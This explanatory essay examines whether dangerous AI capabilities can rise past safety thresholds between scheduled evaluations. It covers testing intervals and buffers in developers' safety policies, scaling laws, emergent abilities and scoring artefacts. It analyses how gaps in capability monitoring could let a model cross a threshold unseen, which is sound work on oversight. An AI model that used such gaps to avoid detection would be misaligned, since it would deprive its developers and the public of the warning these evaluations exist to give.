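# Whether dangerous AI capabilities can jump between assessments

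## What counts as a jump between two assessments?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. The large AI developers run these evaluations on their most advanced models. Many developers have committed to basing a model's safeguards on its measured capabilities, as Kwa, West and colleagues note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A developer's policy sets a threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model's files or filters on its answers.

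Good tests take a long time to develop and run. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, trials of whether OpenAI's GPT-4 helped people plan biological attacks took almost a year after the model's release. Developers therefore let a certain amount of computing, time or number of releases pass between rounds of testing, which is called the assessment interval. Since models keep improving in the meantime, a cautious developer sets the alarm to go off somewhat below the threshold. The gap between the two levels is the buffer. It is meant to prevent an unseen crossing, in which a model passes the threshold between two assessments after the first raised no alarm.

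### How training turns into capability

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. An algorithm improves the predictions by adjusting the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers that start out random. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Perplexity is another way to express the same quantity. Post-training covers everything after pretraining, such as practice on examples of good answers. Since 2024 it has often included reasoning RL, reinforcement learning that trains the model to work through long chains of thought before it answers. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

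Research on scaling laws has found that loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers add computing power, data and parameters. CSET describes performance on individual tasks as "more choppy". Much of the dispute over testing intervals is about which of these patterns dangerous capabilities follow.

Developers often measure scale by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This understates progress, because better algorithms achieve more with each operation. Effective compute corrects for that. If a new method achieves with one operation what used to take six, each operation counts as six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives sixfold as its central estimate for one year of algorithmic progress, but its estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold. The time between tests is therefore uncertain too if the interval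 is defined in effective compute. If a developer promises to test after every tenfold increase but never builds a larger training run, better algorithms alone would trigger a test after about 15 months at sixfold a year, or about seven months at fiftyfold. With no algorithmic progress, the test would never fall due.

### One curve, four kinds of jump

People use the word "jump" for at least four things, and a made-up example helps to keep them apart. Suppose a developer tests its models on a set of hazardous tasks, and the share that a model completes depends only on effective compute:

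success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(x − 1)))

Here x is the number of tenfold increases since some starting point. The table follows this one curve through a hundredfold increase. The months in the third column are based on effective compute growing tenfold a year. In the fourth column, the pace of that growth doubles on a logarithmic scale after month 6. The last column treats the whole range as a single long training run, on the rough assumption that a model from a run stopped partway is as capable as one from a complete run of that size.

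| Effective compute (start = 1) | Success rate | Month, steady growth | Month, faster growth after month 6 | Share of one training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 1.8 | 5% | 3 | 3 | 1.8% |
| 3.2 | 12% | 6 | 6 | 3.2% |
| 5.6 | 27% | 9 | 7.5 | 5.6% |
| 10 | 50% | 12 | 9 | 10% |
| 18 | 73% | 15 | 10.5 | 18% |
| 32 | 88% | 18 | 12 | 32% |
| 56 | 95% | 21 | 13.5 | 56% |
| 100 | 98% | 24 | 15 | 100% |

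A discontinuity is a change in ability that passes through no intermediate values as scale or training increases. The formula has no discontinuity, because it passes through every success rate between 2% and 98%. But a developer that tested only the first and last rows would see 2% and then 98%, just as it would if there were a discontinuity. Testing more often narrows the range of compute in which the rise must have happened, but it can't prove that the rise took no additional compute.

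The curve rises steeply but continuously, and how steep it looks depends on the horizontal axis. On a logarithmic scale of compute, it is a symmetrical S. When plotted against the steps of the single training run, the success rate climbs much more abruptly, reaching 50% in the first tenth of the run and 88% within the first third, and then hardly changes.

A trend break is a lasting change in the rate at which capability grows. The fourth column has one at month 6, though the relation between compute and success has not changed, so a chart with compute on the horizontal axis would show no break. A likely real case comes from Ho and colleagues, who combined many benchmarks into one capability score and found that the best models gained 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 a year afterwards. In their simulations, with moderate noise, the method took two to three months to detect a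 doubling of pace, and it also raised false alarms in 38% of the simulated histories that contained no acceleration. Until someone notices a doubling, a six-month interval between assessments allows as much growth as a year did before.

Finally, a jump can mean a large gap between two released models, which depends partly on which models a company chooses to release. If a company releases only the models in the second and sixth rows, the score of its public models rises from 5% to 73% in one step. A competitor with the same technology that also releases every model in between never adds more than 23 points at a time.

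*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example based on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours on software tasks, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months, their long-run pace, Opus 4.6 would have reached about 6.4 hours. If they had doubled every four months, as some fits suggest they have since 2024, it would have reached about 7.7. The 95% confidence interval for the twelve-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours and includes both figures, so this measurement alone cannot establish that capability jumped ahead of its trend, though it may well have.

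For testing, the useful definition of a "jump" is a gain between two successive assessments that is much larger than the earlier trend predicts. Any of the four patterns can, but need not, produce one.

### What a testing scheme needs

If the alarm on the same curve goes off at a success rate of 30% and the threshold is 60%, the buffer is 30 percentage points. In the worst case, a model scores just under 30% at one assessment and passes. The only requirement for the next assessment to come in time is that the model gains less than the buffer in between. The shape of the curve between the two assessments doesn't matter, so mathematical continuity is neither necessary nor sufficient for catching the model in time.

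If the developer tests at every row of the table, which means every 1.8-fold increase in effective compute, the requirement holds, because the score rises by slightly less than 25 points even over the steepest stretch of that width. If it tests at every second row, the score can rise by 46 points between tests, and the guarantee no longer holds. Whether any harm follows then depends on where the testing happens to start. Tests that start at the top row return 2%, 12% and 50%, and the third result sets off the alarm before the model reaches the threshold. Tests that start one row lower return 5%, 27% and 73%, so the model crosses the threshold unseen between the second and third tests, even though the curve is continuous.

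There could also be a real discontinuity, where a component skill emerges at one exact amount of compute and immediately raises the success rate by 5 points. With a test at every row, the largest possible gain between tests would still be just under 30 points, so the scheme would still work.

However, the usable buffer is smaller than the nominal one. Running an evaluation and putting safeguards in place take time, and if training continues meanwhile, the buffer has to cover that growth too. It also has to cover measurement error, since a model that scores just under the alarm threshold may really be above it. A developer never knows the curve beforehand, so it has to judge how likely an oversized gain is, which requires a probabilistic model and a longer record of past gains.

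### Two rulers: the ECI and the time horizon

To compare a gain with a buffer one needs a scale, and two are in wide use. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI, combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which has the same S shape as the example above:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A statistical procedure finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores together, so even models that never took the same test can be compared. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) is at 150.

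The slope alone can make the same progress look sudden or gradual. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same estimated difficulty, yet a model needs about 13 ECI points to climb from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. Scores listed by Epoch AI for the two anchor models, at 130 and 150 on the index, also show this effect. They rose from 7% to 87% on a mock version of a hard school mathematics contest, but from 1% to 25% on FrontierMath, a collection of much harder problems. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, GPT-4 had already scored 92% at an index value of about 126, which left little room for improvement.

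The time horizon has a more concrete unit, the time a task takes a skilled human. Kwa and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit evaluator METR, assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software and machine learning. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, in over 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours. Models then tried each task about eight times. For each model, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of the human time. The model's horizon is the task length at which that curve passes 50%. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. At an 80% success rate, horizons are between a quarter and a sixth as long. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that public models were improving rapidly at skills relevant to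 AI research and development, and that these skills were getting harder to measure.

The growth rate of time horizons can be estimated more reliably than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in those timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) gives error bars of roughly a factor of two in each direction, and finds horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software. This complicates testing because thresholds are set at a level of capability, and a buffer of one doubling would be no wider than the error on a single measurement.

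### Capability has no natural vertical axis

A deeper objection to both scales is that a point on either has no natural size. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the ECI scale arbitrary, and GPT-5, which now scores 150, scored 2.65 in the earlier paper by Ho and colleagues. The FAQ also describes the scale as linear, so a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. But this assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-curve, only shifted and stretched. A different curve might fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently.

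Whether progress in time horizons looks smooth depends partly on whether it is measured in hours or doublings. In hours, the horizon grew more from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 than it had from the first language models to Opus 4.5, by seven hours compared with five. In doublings, it grew by about 1.3, compared with some 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5. Changing the scale can make a steep curve straight or a straight line curved, but no continuous change of scale can remove a true discontinuity.

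The basic requirement is that no model may go from below the alarm to above the threshold within one interval. Whether this requirement is met does not depend on the units. The result is the same in hours, doublings or index points, or on any other scale that puts better models higher. The units do matter when a developer wants to predict whether the requirement will be met, because the developer has to infer the next gain from gains lower down the scale.

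*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) shows that comparing time horizons by ratio can mislead. It reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. Difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. A buffer between 3 and 30 minutes would therefore have been far smaller than it looked. The best models' horizons now fall among longer tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect those tasks to be free of similar flat stretches.

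## How far apart are the tests, and what growth do they assume?

Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each set an interval between assessments, measured by growth in effective compute. Anthropic chose a fourfold increase, OpenAI a twofold increase and Google a sixfold increase. By July 2026, all three had replaced those intervals with rules based on releases, a reporting schedule or a judgement of how much a model has improved.

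### The original numbers

Anthropic (2023) published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It committed to testing for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. The three-month limit was meant to catch gains from better tools and from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on narrower material), which can make a model more capable without a larger training run. The rule was therefore safe only if three months of such gains added less than the buffer.

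Developers train models in discrete sizes, testing a half-trained model takes effort, and a serious evaluation can take a long time, so a company that means to stop short of a threshold may overshoot it. Anthropic therefore aimed for a buffer of sixfold effective compute, larger than the fourfold interval between tests, "so model training can continue safely while evaluations take place". The policy gives no reason for choosing a fourfold interval, but suggests that more dangerous models might need a test at every doubling of effective compute. If a model turned out to have passed the next threshold during training, Anthropic would lock down access to it, consider deleting it and then revise the policy, for instance by testing more often.

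OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) had the shortest interval. OpenAI said it would test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. It gave no reason for the factor of two and set no buffer in compute. It relied on forecasts, applying restrictions when a model reached a given risk level or when staff predicted that it would. In one invented scenario, staff discover a much better way of prompting a model, and their updated estimates put the company within six months of the highest risk level in cybersecurity, which gives them time to prepare. This works only if the dangerous capability itself grows predictably.

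Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large, but did not say why it chose six. The buffer matched the interval, so Google had to be confident that the alarm would go off before a model came within sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a threshold.

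### How interval and buffer fit together

Suppose a model would reach the threshold at 60 units of effective compute. A sixfold buffer puts the alarm at 10 units. In the worst case, the developer tests the model just below 10 units and the alarm doesn't go off. Under Anthropic's rule, the next test comes at just under 40 units. The alarm goes off then, and effective compute still has to grow by half to reach the threshold. If the training run took 60 days to get to 40 units, it will reach 60 units after another 30 days on the same hardware. Anthropic would have about a month to finish the evaluation and either put safeguards in place or stop training.

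Under Google's rule, the next test could come at just under 60 units, with almost no time left. Google's wording allowed an earlier alarm but did not require one. It also listed compute and fine-tuning as alternatives, so a model that gained nearly sixfold effective compute and nearly three months of fine-tuning between two tests could advance further than either allowance alone would permit.

The table compares the three intervals. The third column assumes that effective compute grows tenfold a year, and the fourth uses the made-up success curve from the previous section.

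| Original policy | Compute interval | Time until the next test | Largest gain between tests | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2× | 3.6 months | 29 points | None in compute |
| Anthropic | 4× | 7.2 months | 54 points | 6× |
| Google | 6× | 9.3 months | 65 points | At least 6× |

At this pace, Anthropic and Google would reach their three-month limits well before the compute limits. The compute limits would matter mostly during a single large training run, when the total compute used so far can quadruple within weeks.

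This scheme works however steep the curve is, provided the developer sets the alarm at the right score. That is hard, because the developer has to know what score a model will get at 10 units before anyone has built one at 60. On the made-up curve, a model reaches the 60% success threshold at an effective compute of about 12.6. At one sixth of that, 2.1, it succeeds only 6% of the time. The 30% alarm from the earlier example wouldn't go off until about half the threshold compute. On a steeper curve, the score at one sixth of the threshold compute might be too close to zero to measure, and if the ability appeared all at once, there would be no lower score at which to set an alarm.

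The fixed intervals were based on the assumptions that weaker signs of a dangerous ability would appear at about a sixth of the compute that produces the full ability, and that developers would recognise those signs before seeing how the ability grew with more compute.

### What the companies require now

Anthropic gave up the second assumption first. In October 2024, it kept the fourfold rule but dropped the sixfold buffer, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict with confidence how large a buffer should be. Instead, it required informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's abilities, and an argument that the model was far enough from the threshold.

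The same revision extended the time limit from three months to six. According to Anthropic, the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and better methods. That is a sensible reason to test less often, but Anthropic did not claim that progress had slowed. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it rises 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six.

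Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, has no compute interval. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that it judges to pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. This schedule does not say how often anyone must run a test. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The scheme is safe only if staff notice such a model in time, which could be hard if the model had improved at one hazardous task and little else.

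Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite by saying that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take longer than the interval between assessments, and more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

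Anthropic soon applied the new rule for the first time. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, includes the extra analysis because Anthropic judged the model significantly more capable than its predecessor. Anthropic published the card on 7 April, six weeks after it made an early version of the model available internally. It had reviewed the model's alignment for 24 hours before that internal release, the first time it had set aside a period for such a review.

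A fixed compute interval also had the advantage of bringing tests closer together when AI progress sped up, which a schedule of one report every three to six months does not do by itself. One of the thresholds in version 3.4 is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research. In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year of doubled progress. The old fourfold rule would have required a test about every seven and a half months at the first pace and every four months at the second.

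The planned response to an alarm has also changed. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause training if the necessary safeguards were not ready. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the company no longer implies it will pause whenever it cannot keep risks acceptable. They doubted that it would ever have done so, and they see value in the new reports. Version 3.4 still commits Anthropic to delays in some circumstances, for instance if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. But a buffer only gives the company time to respond, and that time is less useful if it keeps training anyway.

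Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps the buffer but no longer gives a number. Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model externally. For later versions of the same model, it first checks whether abilities have changed materially, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origin. Alarms must still flag a threshold that a model might reach before the next full assessment. Google may test more often, or move the alarms, if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer has become too small. The buffer therefore has to cover everything that a new model gains over the last one assessed, and Google has to notice any acceleration in progress before the buffer is used up.

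OpenAI moved to release-based testing in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains. OpenAI tests a model during development only if its forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release. The framework's section on when to test no longer mentions a doubling of effective compute.

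OpenAI said that advances in reasoning had let it unlock new capabilities with less training than before and release better models more often. It wanted automated tests that could keep up, with slower expert studies from time to time to check them. When it announced the change, OpenAI added that some improvements came without any major new training run. A rule that requires testing only when compute doubles could miss those improvements.

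In 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* added only that risk assessment "may" take place throughout a model's lifecycle. In August, after early signs that an unreleased model might have reached OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment.

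### Why developers might expect smooth growth

The best evidence for smoothness comes from pretraining loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and found that loss followed a power law:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Some trends in their data held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Under this formula, loss falls by about 3.4% when compute doubles, 6.7% when it quadruples and 8.6% when it grows sixfold, whether the model is small or large, so it is natural to set testing intervals as multiples of compute.

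The companies also used loss in measuring effective compute. Anthropic proposed to track effective compute through measures such as loss on a test set, and Google defined it with the help of scaling laws. Loss will therefore look smooth when plotted against effective compute, almost by construction. But scaling laws describe average prediction error, so they can't be used to tell whether the ability to carry out a cyberattack also rises smoothly.

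Another argument for smoothness is based on how often technologies of any kind have leapt ahead. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined nearly forty technological trends. For each trend, it collected record values over time, such as the longest bridge span or the highest temperature at which a material superconducts. For each new record, it fitted a trend to the progress up to that point and calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate the record had delivered at once. A "discontinuity" in this sense is therefore closer to what the previous section called a jump.

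AI Impacts found ten events that clearly delivered more than a hundred years of progress at once on at least one measure. They include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and a superconductor discovered in the 1980s. It found another 53 that were smaller or less certain. Many of the trends span centuries, so large leaps were rare in any given year. Such leaps were probably rarer still across technology as a whole, because some of the cases AI Impacts studied were ones people had suggested as likely discontinuities.

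The AI Impacts study is good evidence against expecting a century of progress overnight, but much weaker evidence about jumps between tests. It counted only jumps equal to ten or more years of progress. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a sixfold buffer covers about nine months of progress. A one-year jump would exceed that buffer but be too small for the study to count.

### Christiano, Yudkowsky and warning time

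Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had a long dispute over whether powerful AI would arrive with warning. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will build a slightly worse one that already matters a great deal. He reasoned that many people are trying to make useful systems, so they are unlikely to miss a huge and easy improvement. He predicted that the world economy would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. If so, people would see powerful AI at work for years before the most extreme changes.

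Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected much less warning. In his written debates with Christiano, published in 2021, he granted that measures like loss may fall smoothly, but said nobody knew in advance which level of loss would bring which ability. He pointed to human evolution, where fairly modest changes to a primate brain led to science and rockets, with no long period in which chimpanzees were nearly as good at them. He also thought that regulation and slow adoption could keep AI's economic effects small until very late, so there might be no economic warning at all. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology, whereas AI developers aim for useful abilities at every step.

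Christiano's view also influenced the tests, because Anthropic designed its 2023 commitments in the spirit of a framework he was developing with ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. If he is right, weaker versions of a dangerous ability should exist for early tests to detect. But if Yudkowsky is right, the model may show no useful sign at a sixth of the compute, or evaluators may not know which sign to look for. The blogger thezvi raised a similar worry in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, that OpenAI's plan to learn from successive releases could fail in just the most dangerous cases, where something discontinuous happens.

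Christiano's position does not justify any of the intervals. He expects years of warning about changes in the world economy, whereas the tests are meant to give warning of one dangerous ability in one company's next model. A model could cross a threshold between two tests three months apart in an economy that takes four years to double. Some tests could still be useful if Yudkowsky is right, because a model could get gradually better at helping a novice grow a pathogen even if general intelligence arrived abruptly.

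Christiano and Yudkowsky also forecast whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of about two, which is modest evidence from a single case. But both men had thought it unlikely less than four years earlier.

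## Do abilities only seem sudden because of how they are scored?

The fixed testing intervals depended on weaker signs of a dangerous ability appearing well before the full ability. In 2022, two papers described abilities that seemed to appear without these signs. Models failed at a task at every size up to some point, and then the next larger model could do it. Critics replied that the scoring had hidden earlier progress. This matters to developers because a better test can reveal earlier progress only if it happened.

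### The original claims

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model's average loss is predictable, but its ability at a particular task may not be. The paper compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days. One task is a tiny part of what a model can write, so the model's ability at it can change quickly while the average loss barely changes.

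The clearest example from Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, was three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, followed a similar pattern. Guessing gives 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. In programming, a family of Google models solved 6% of problems at 68 billion parameters and 13% at 138 billion, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful abilities might appear in the same way.

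Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, named the phenomenon, calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They gathered dozens of examples, most of them from the GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla, LaMDA and PaLM model families. Typically, scores stay close to the level of random guessing until models reach a certain scale, and then rise well above it. The table lists some of these scales.

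| Task | Model family | Training compute (operations) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 1.3 × 10²² | 7.1 billion |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| MMLU exam, 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| MMLU exam, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 5.0 × 10²³ | 70 billion |
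| Answering truthfully where people often err | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
| Telling apart the meanings of a word in context | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

The last row shows how badly a forecast can go wrong. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on this task, and its developers suspected that the network's design was to blame. But PaLM, which had the same basic design, succeeded once Google made it large enough.

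The scale at which an ability appears can vary between model families. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* also lists 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance although LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice its size had not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. A developer therefore can't assume that its model lacks a dangerous ability just because it was trained with less compute than another company's model needed to gain that ability.

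Some of the suddenness also comes from gaps between the models. There was no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and the 175-billion model took about 13 times as much compute to train as the 13-billion one. Under the old fourfold or sixfold rules, a developer would have had to test at least once within that gap.

### How scoring can turn steady progress into a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of score had created many of these jumps. Suppose a task has L steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent of each other, the chance of getting through the first two steps is p × p, through the first three p × p × p, and so on:

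success rate on the whole task = p^L

In an addition problem, each digit of the answer is a step. The table applies the formula to a 32-step task, and its last column gives the chance that a tester sees no successes in 20 runs.

| Success rate per step | Success rate on the whole task | Chance of no success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 98% |
| 90% | 3% | 50% |
| 95% | 19% | 1% |
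| 98% | 52% | Almost none |
| 99% | 72% | Almost none |

A score that gives credit for each correct step would show a model improving from 80% to 90% to 98%. On the all-or-nothing score, the same model goes from almost zero to 3% to 52%.

It is tempting to conclude that long tasks must produce especially sharp jumps, but this depends on what one compares the score with. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

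−log(success rate) = L × (−log p)

and −log p is the model's loss on a single step. If that loss halves, the overall success rate rises to its own square root, for instance from 3% to about 19%, or from 52% to 72%. This holds for any number of steps. A longer task delays the rise, but the rise is no steeper relative to the loss.

In the earlier example, the alarm goes off at a success rate of 30% and the threshold is 60%. A model can therefore go from below the alarm to above the threshold between two tests only if its loss per step falls by a factor of more than 2.36. So all-or-nothing scoring defeats regular testing only when errors on the task fall quickly.

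In GPT-3's case, the loss per step did fall quickly. By the same formula, it fell about elevenfold as accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80%, while compute rose about 13-fold. Under the power law that Kaplan and colleagues found, that increase in compute would have reduced average loss by only 12%. Multiplying errors across steps can therefore explain why accuracy stayed near zero for so long, but not why the larger model became so much better at arithmetic than the trend in average loss would suggest.

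### Three tests of the rebuttal

Schaeffer and colleagues first had four models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones, and scored the same answers in two ways. Accuracy, which requires every digit to be right, jumped at the largest model, but the number of digits that would have to change to correct the answer fell smoothly as models grew. They then generated many more test questions and found that even the smallest models got some sums entirely right. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

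This is good evidence that the smaller models had made progress that the usual score didn't show. It is weaker evidence that the progress was smooth, because there were only four models, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. A sudden improvement between those two sizes would have looked much the same.

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks for language models. If the jumps came from the models, they should show up under most reasonable scores. But more than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed for BIG-Bench appeared under just two scores. One requires the output to match the target text exactly, and the other gives a point only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. Both scores are common, so the percentage alone doesn't prove much. However, when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored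 LaMDA's answers on several of these tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth, the jumps disappeared.

Finally, the researchers deliberately created jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported such jumps. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as size increased. When they counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got a similar effect by requiring a network to classify several handwritten characters correctly in a row. These experiments show that scoring can make smooth progress look like a jump, but they don't show that it did so in any particular language model.

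Schaeffer and colleagues conclude, more modestly than their paper's title suggests, that some reported emergent abilities seem to be products of the analysis. They do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### What a score of zero can hide

Every test has a measurement resolution, the smallest success rate that it can tell apart from zero. If a model's true success rate is r, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − r)^n. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with n failures at 95% confidence, one sets this equal to 5%:

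(1 − r)^n = 0.05

If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 14%. If it fails all of 100 attempts, the limit is 3%. To rule out a success rate of 1%, a tester needs about 300 failures without a success.

On the 32-step task, a true success rate of 14% corresponds to a model that gets each step right about 94% of the time. A developer that sees 20 failures may think the model is far from succeeding, even though its loss per step only has to fall to about a quarter of its current value for it to reach the 60% threshold.

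Giving a model more attempts at each problem makes it possible to measure lower success rates. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called PassUntil. The model attempts each problem until it has succeeded once or twice, and its success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Easy problems take only a few attempts, so most of the computing goes to the hard ones. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per problem, the method can measure success rates of around 0.001%.

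In one study, researchers trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. On tasks where an ordinary test would have scored the smaller models at zero, they found tiny success rates that grew steadily with model size. Using the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted that the largest would solve 5.987% of a set of short programming problems, and it solved 5.990%. They were less accurate on a puzzle that asks which film a string of emoji stands for, predicting 0.31% when the actual rate was 0.26%. The extrapolation was also short. The largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest, and about 2.6 times as much training compute, because the amount of training data grew with model size. Under the old rule of testing at every fourfold increase in compute, a forecast that short would reach the next test only if the test came early.

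PassUntil also has practical limits. It doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because random guessing soon produces the right option. It needs an automatic way to recognise success. That exists for a program that has to run or a hacking exercise that ends with finding a secret string of text, but not for a plan to grow a pathogen. It also suits short tasks better than long ones. On the 32-step task, a model with an 80% chance of getting each step right would need over 1,200 attempts, on average, to succeed once.

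Better resolution didn't remove all the surprises, either. Hu and colleagues tested models on eight tasks that required picking up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, performance improved at an accelerating rate that their scaling formula could not fit. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts.

Hu and colleagues showed mathematically that multiplying the success rates of a task's steps can't cause this kind of acceleration. If each step improves according to the scaling formula, the hardest step soon limits performance on the whole task, and growth slows. They suggest instead that a network contains several mechanisms for the same task, and that performance improves faster when a better one takes over. Their only evidence is that a curve based on two mechanisms fits the data well. But if they are right, even a very precise measurement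 of a small model could give a poor prediction for a larger one, because it would measure a mechanism that the larger model no longer uses.

### Partial credit on hazardous tasks

If all-or-nothing scores hide progress, assessors can give credit for steps instead. A laboratory trial shows how much difference this can make. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience spend up to eight weeks on tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly gave 77 people access to the internet and the leading language models, with safety filters off, and gave the other 76 access to only the internet.

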